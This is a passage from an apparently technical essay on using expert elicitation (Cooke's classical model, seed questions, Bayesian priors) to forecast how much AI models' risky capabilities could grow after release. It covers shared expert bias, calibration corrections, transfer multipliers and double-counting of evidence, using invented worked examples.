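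Panels' estimates of harm are even harder to check, because nobody can observe the harm that would have occurred without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from SaferAI, first models the risk of cyberattacks without AI and then how much AI adds to it. The work included one Delphi process with human experts and another with language models in their place.

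Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on an ongoing test of ordinary forecasting questions. Language models could answer hundreds of seed questions cheaply, which would ease the shortage. But several copies of one model would make much the same mistakes, and the seed answers must be newer than the model's training data.

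### When the whole panel errs in the same direction

Performance weights are relative, so they can't correct a bias that everyone shares. Suppose a panel has only two experts, the one who scored 0.006 and another who had one, four and five answers in the upper three bins, which gives 0.00026. With equal information scores and no cut-off, the first expert gets 96% of the weight, so the pooled estimate comes almost entirely from someone who guessed too low.

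If every expert gives at most a 5% chance to gains above some value, any weighted average of their distributions will too. The average's 95% quantile therefore can't be higher than the highest one on the panel, even if every expert has underestimated the gains. Colson and Cooke's data also suggest that weighting experts by performance helps less when none of them is well calibrated. On new questions, performance weights scored 1.54 times as high as equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 times as high when it was below.

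Shared surprises can also distort experts' calibration scores. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the usual formula treats seed questions as independent, though their answers often share a cause. One unexpected event can then push many answers into the same bin for every expert, and even a well-calibrated expert may get a very poor score. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

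For AI, the common cause could be a new method such as training models to reason, which raised scores on many benchmarks in the same year. Calleo's simplest correction replaces the number of seeds in the formula with the effective number. If the ten seeds in the worked example are equivalent to six independent ones, the calibration score rises from 0.006 to 0.06. Adding questions about the same year barely helps, so seeds should cover several years, domains and types of enhancement.

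The correction makes the comparison between experts fairer, but it doesn't raise anyone's forecast. Colson and Cooke stress that the classical model never adjusts an expert's estimates. An analyst who wants to correct a bias the experts share has to add a separate adjustment to the forecast, with its own uncertainty.

Suppose the panel's pooled forecast for the invented model is a log-odds gain with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of a gain above 1.39, enough to cross the alarm threshold, is then 4%. On the seed questions, actual gains exceeded the panel's medians by 0.4 on average, and the analyst gives that bias a standard deviation of 0.3 because the seeds were few and related. The corrected forecast has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.58, which raises the chance of crossing the threshold to 20%. The size of the correction must come from the seeds,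 because an automatic upward adjustment would have made the SWE-bench forecast worse.

### Where judgments enter the model

Experts can estimate any quantity that the hierarchical model needs but the past cases can't determine. Asking them about things they could in principle observe works better than asking about the model's parameters.

A panel can estimate the class mean *μ* by judging how much a typical model gains. The four scaffold cases gave a mean of 0.49 with a standard error of 0.26. If the panel expects an average gain of 0.8 for hacking, give or take 0.3, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives a combined mean of 0.62. If the spread and shape of the distribution stay the same, the chance of crossing the threshold rises only from 11% to 13%.

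The spread *τ* matters more, but few people have intuitions about it. The analyst can instead ask the panel how far apart the gains of two randomly chosen models would typically be. For normally distributed gains, the median gap is 0.95 times *τ*, so the answer is close to *τ*. If the panel's median answer is about 0.5, a half-normal prior on *τ* should have a width of about 0.75, which is between the two larger widths that Röver and Friede compared.

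Experts can help estimate selective publication from their own unpublished work. An analyst could ask people who build scaffolds how many of their last 20 changes raised the score, and how many of the improvements and the failures they published. If they published 60% of the improvements and 5% of the failures, improvements were 12 times as likely to be published. The analyst can use that ratio directly in Andrews and Kasy's correction.

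For new methods, a panel can estimate how often an invention as important as chain of thought will appear. If the panel estimates a 10% chance each year, a model whose weights stay in use for three years has a 27% chance of benefiting from at least one such invention. The size of the resulting gain needs its own probability distribution.

Transfer can be a multiplier *λ*, the log-odds gain on the real task for each unit gained on the benchmark. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) addresses a related problem, moving from benchmark scores to estimates of risk. If the developer's threshold concerns real attacks, the forecast from the four cases depends on *λ* as follows:

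| *λ* | Benchmark gain needed | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.78 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 25% |

The value could plausibly be below 1 if the people who built a scaffold tuned it to the benchmark, or above 1 if the real task has many steps that must all succeed. Participants in the 2025 survey were mostly right about benchmarks, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about AI, which is a reason not to trust experts too much here.

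### Counting the same evidence twice

Experts on elicitation have read the published cases. An analyst who uses their opinions as a prior and then updates on those cases counts the same evidence twice and ends up too confident in the result.

Counting the same evidence twice can have a large effect. If the panel's opinion came only from remembering the four scaffold cases, combining it with the data would be like having eight cases, with each gain listed twice. The estimated chance of crossing the threshold would fall from 11% to 6%, even though the panel had added no new information. Most of the false confidence would be about the spread, *τ*, because eight cases seem to rule out large values that four cases leave open.

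The usual remedy is to ask experts only about what the cases don't cover, such as private gains, unpublished failures and transfer, and to estimate *μ* for well-studied domains from the data alone. This reduces the overlap between their judgments and the public record but doesn't remove it, because an expert's sense of how much remains private probably draws on how large the published gains were.

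SHELF also has experts state the evidence behind their judgments, which helps the analyst avoid counting the same evidence twice. The analyst can remove the cases the experts relied on from the data, or widen the expert prior to allow for the overlap. Experts may not know exactly where their opinions come from, so both corrections are approximate.

The analyst can also show the panel the fitted model, ask for a revised distribution, and use that as the final forecast without updating it on the data again. This avoids counting the data twice, but nobody can inspect how the experts weighed the evidence. Seed questions can test how well they weigh it if the panel revises the same kind of fitted forecast for each past AI model before seeing the result.

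Unpublished retests are the best way to test the expert panel. The experts cannot have used results that the evaluators withheld in their estimates, so the analyst can add each result to the record as a new case once the panel has answered.
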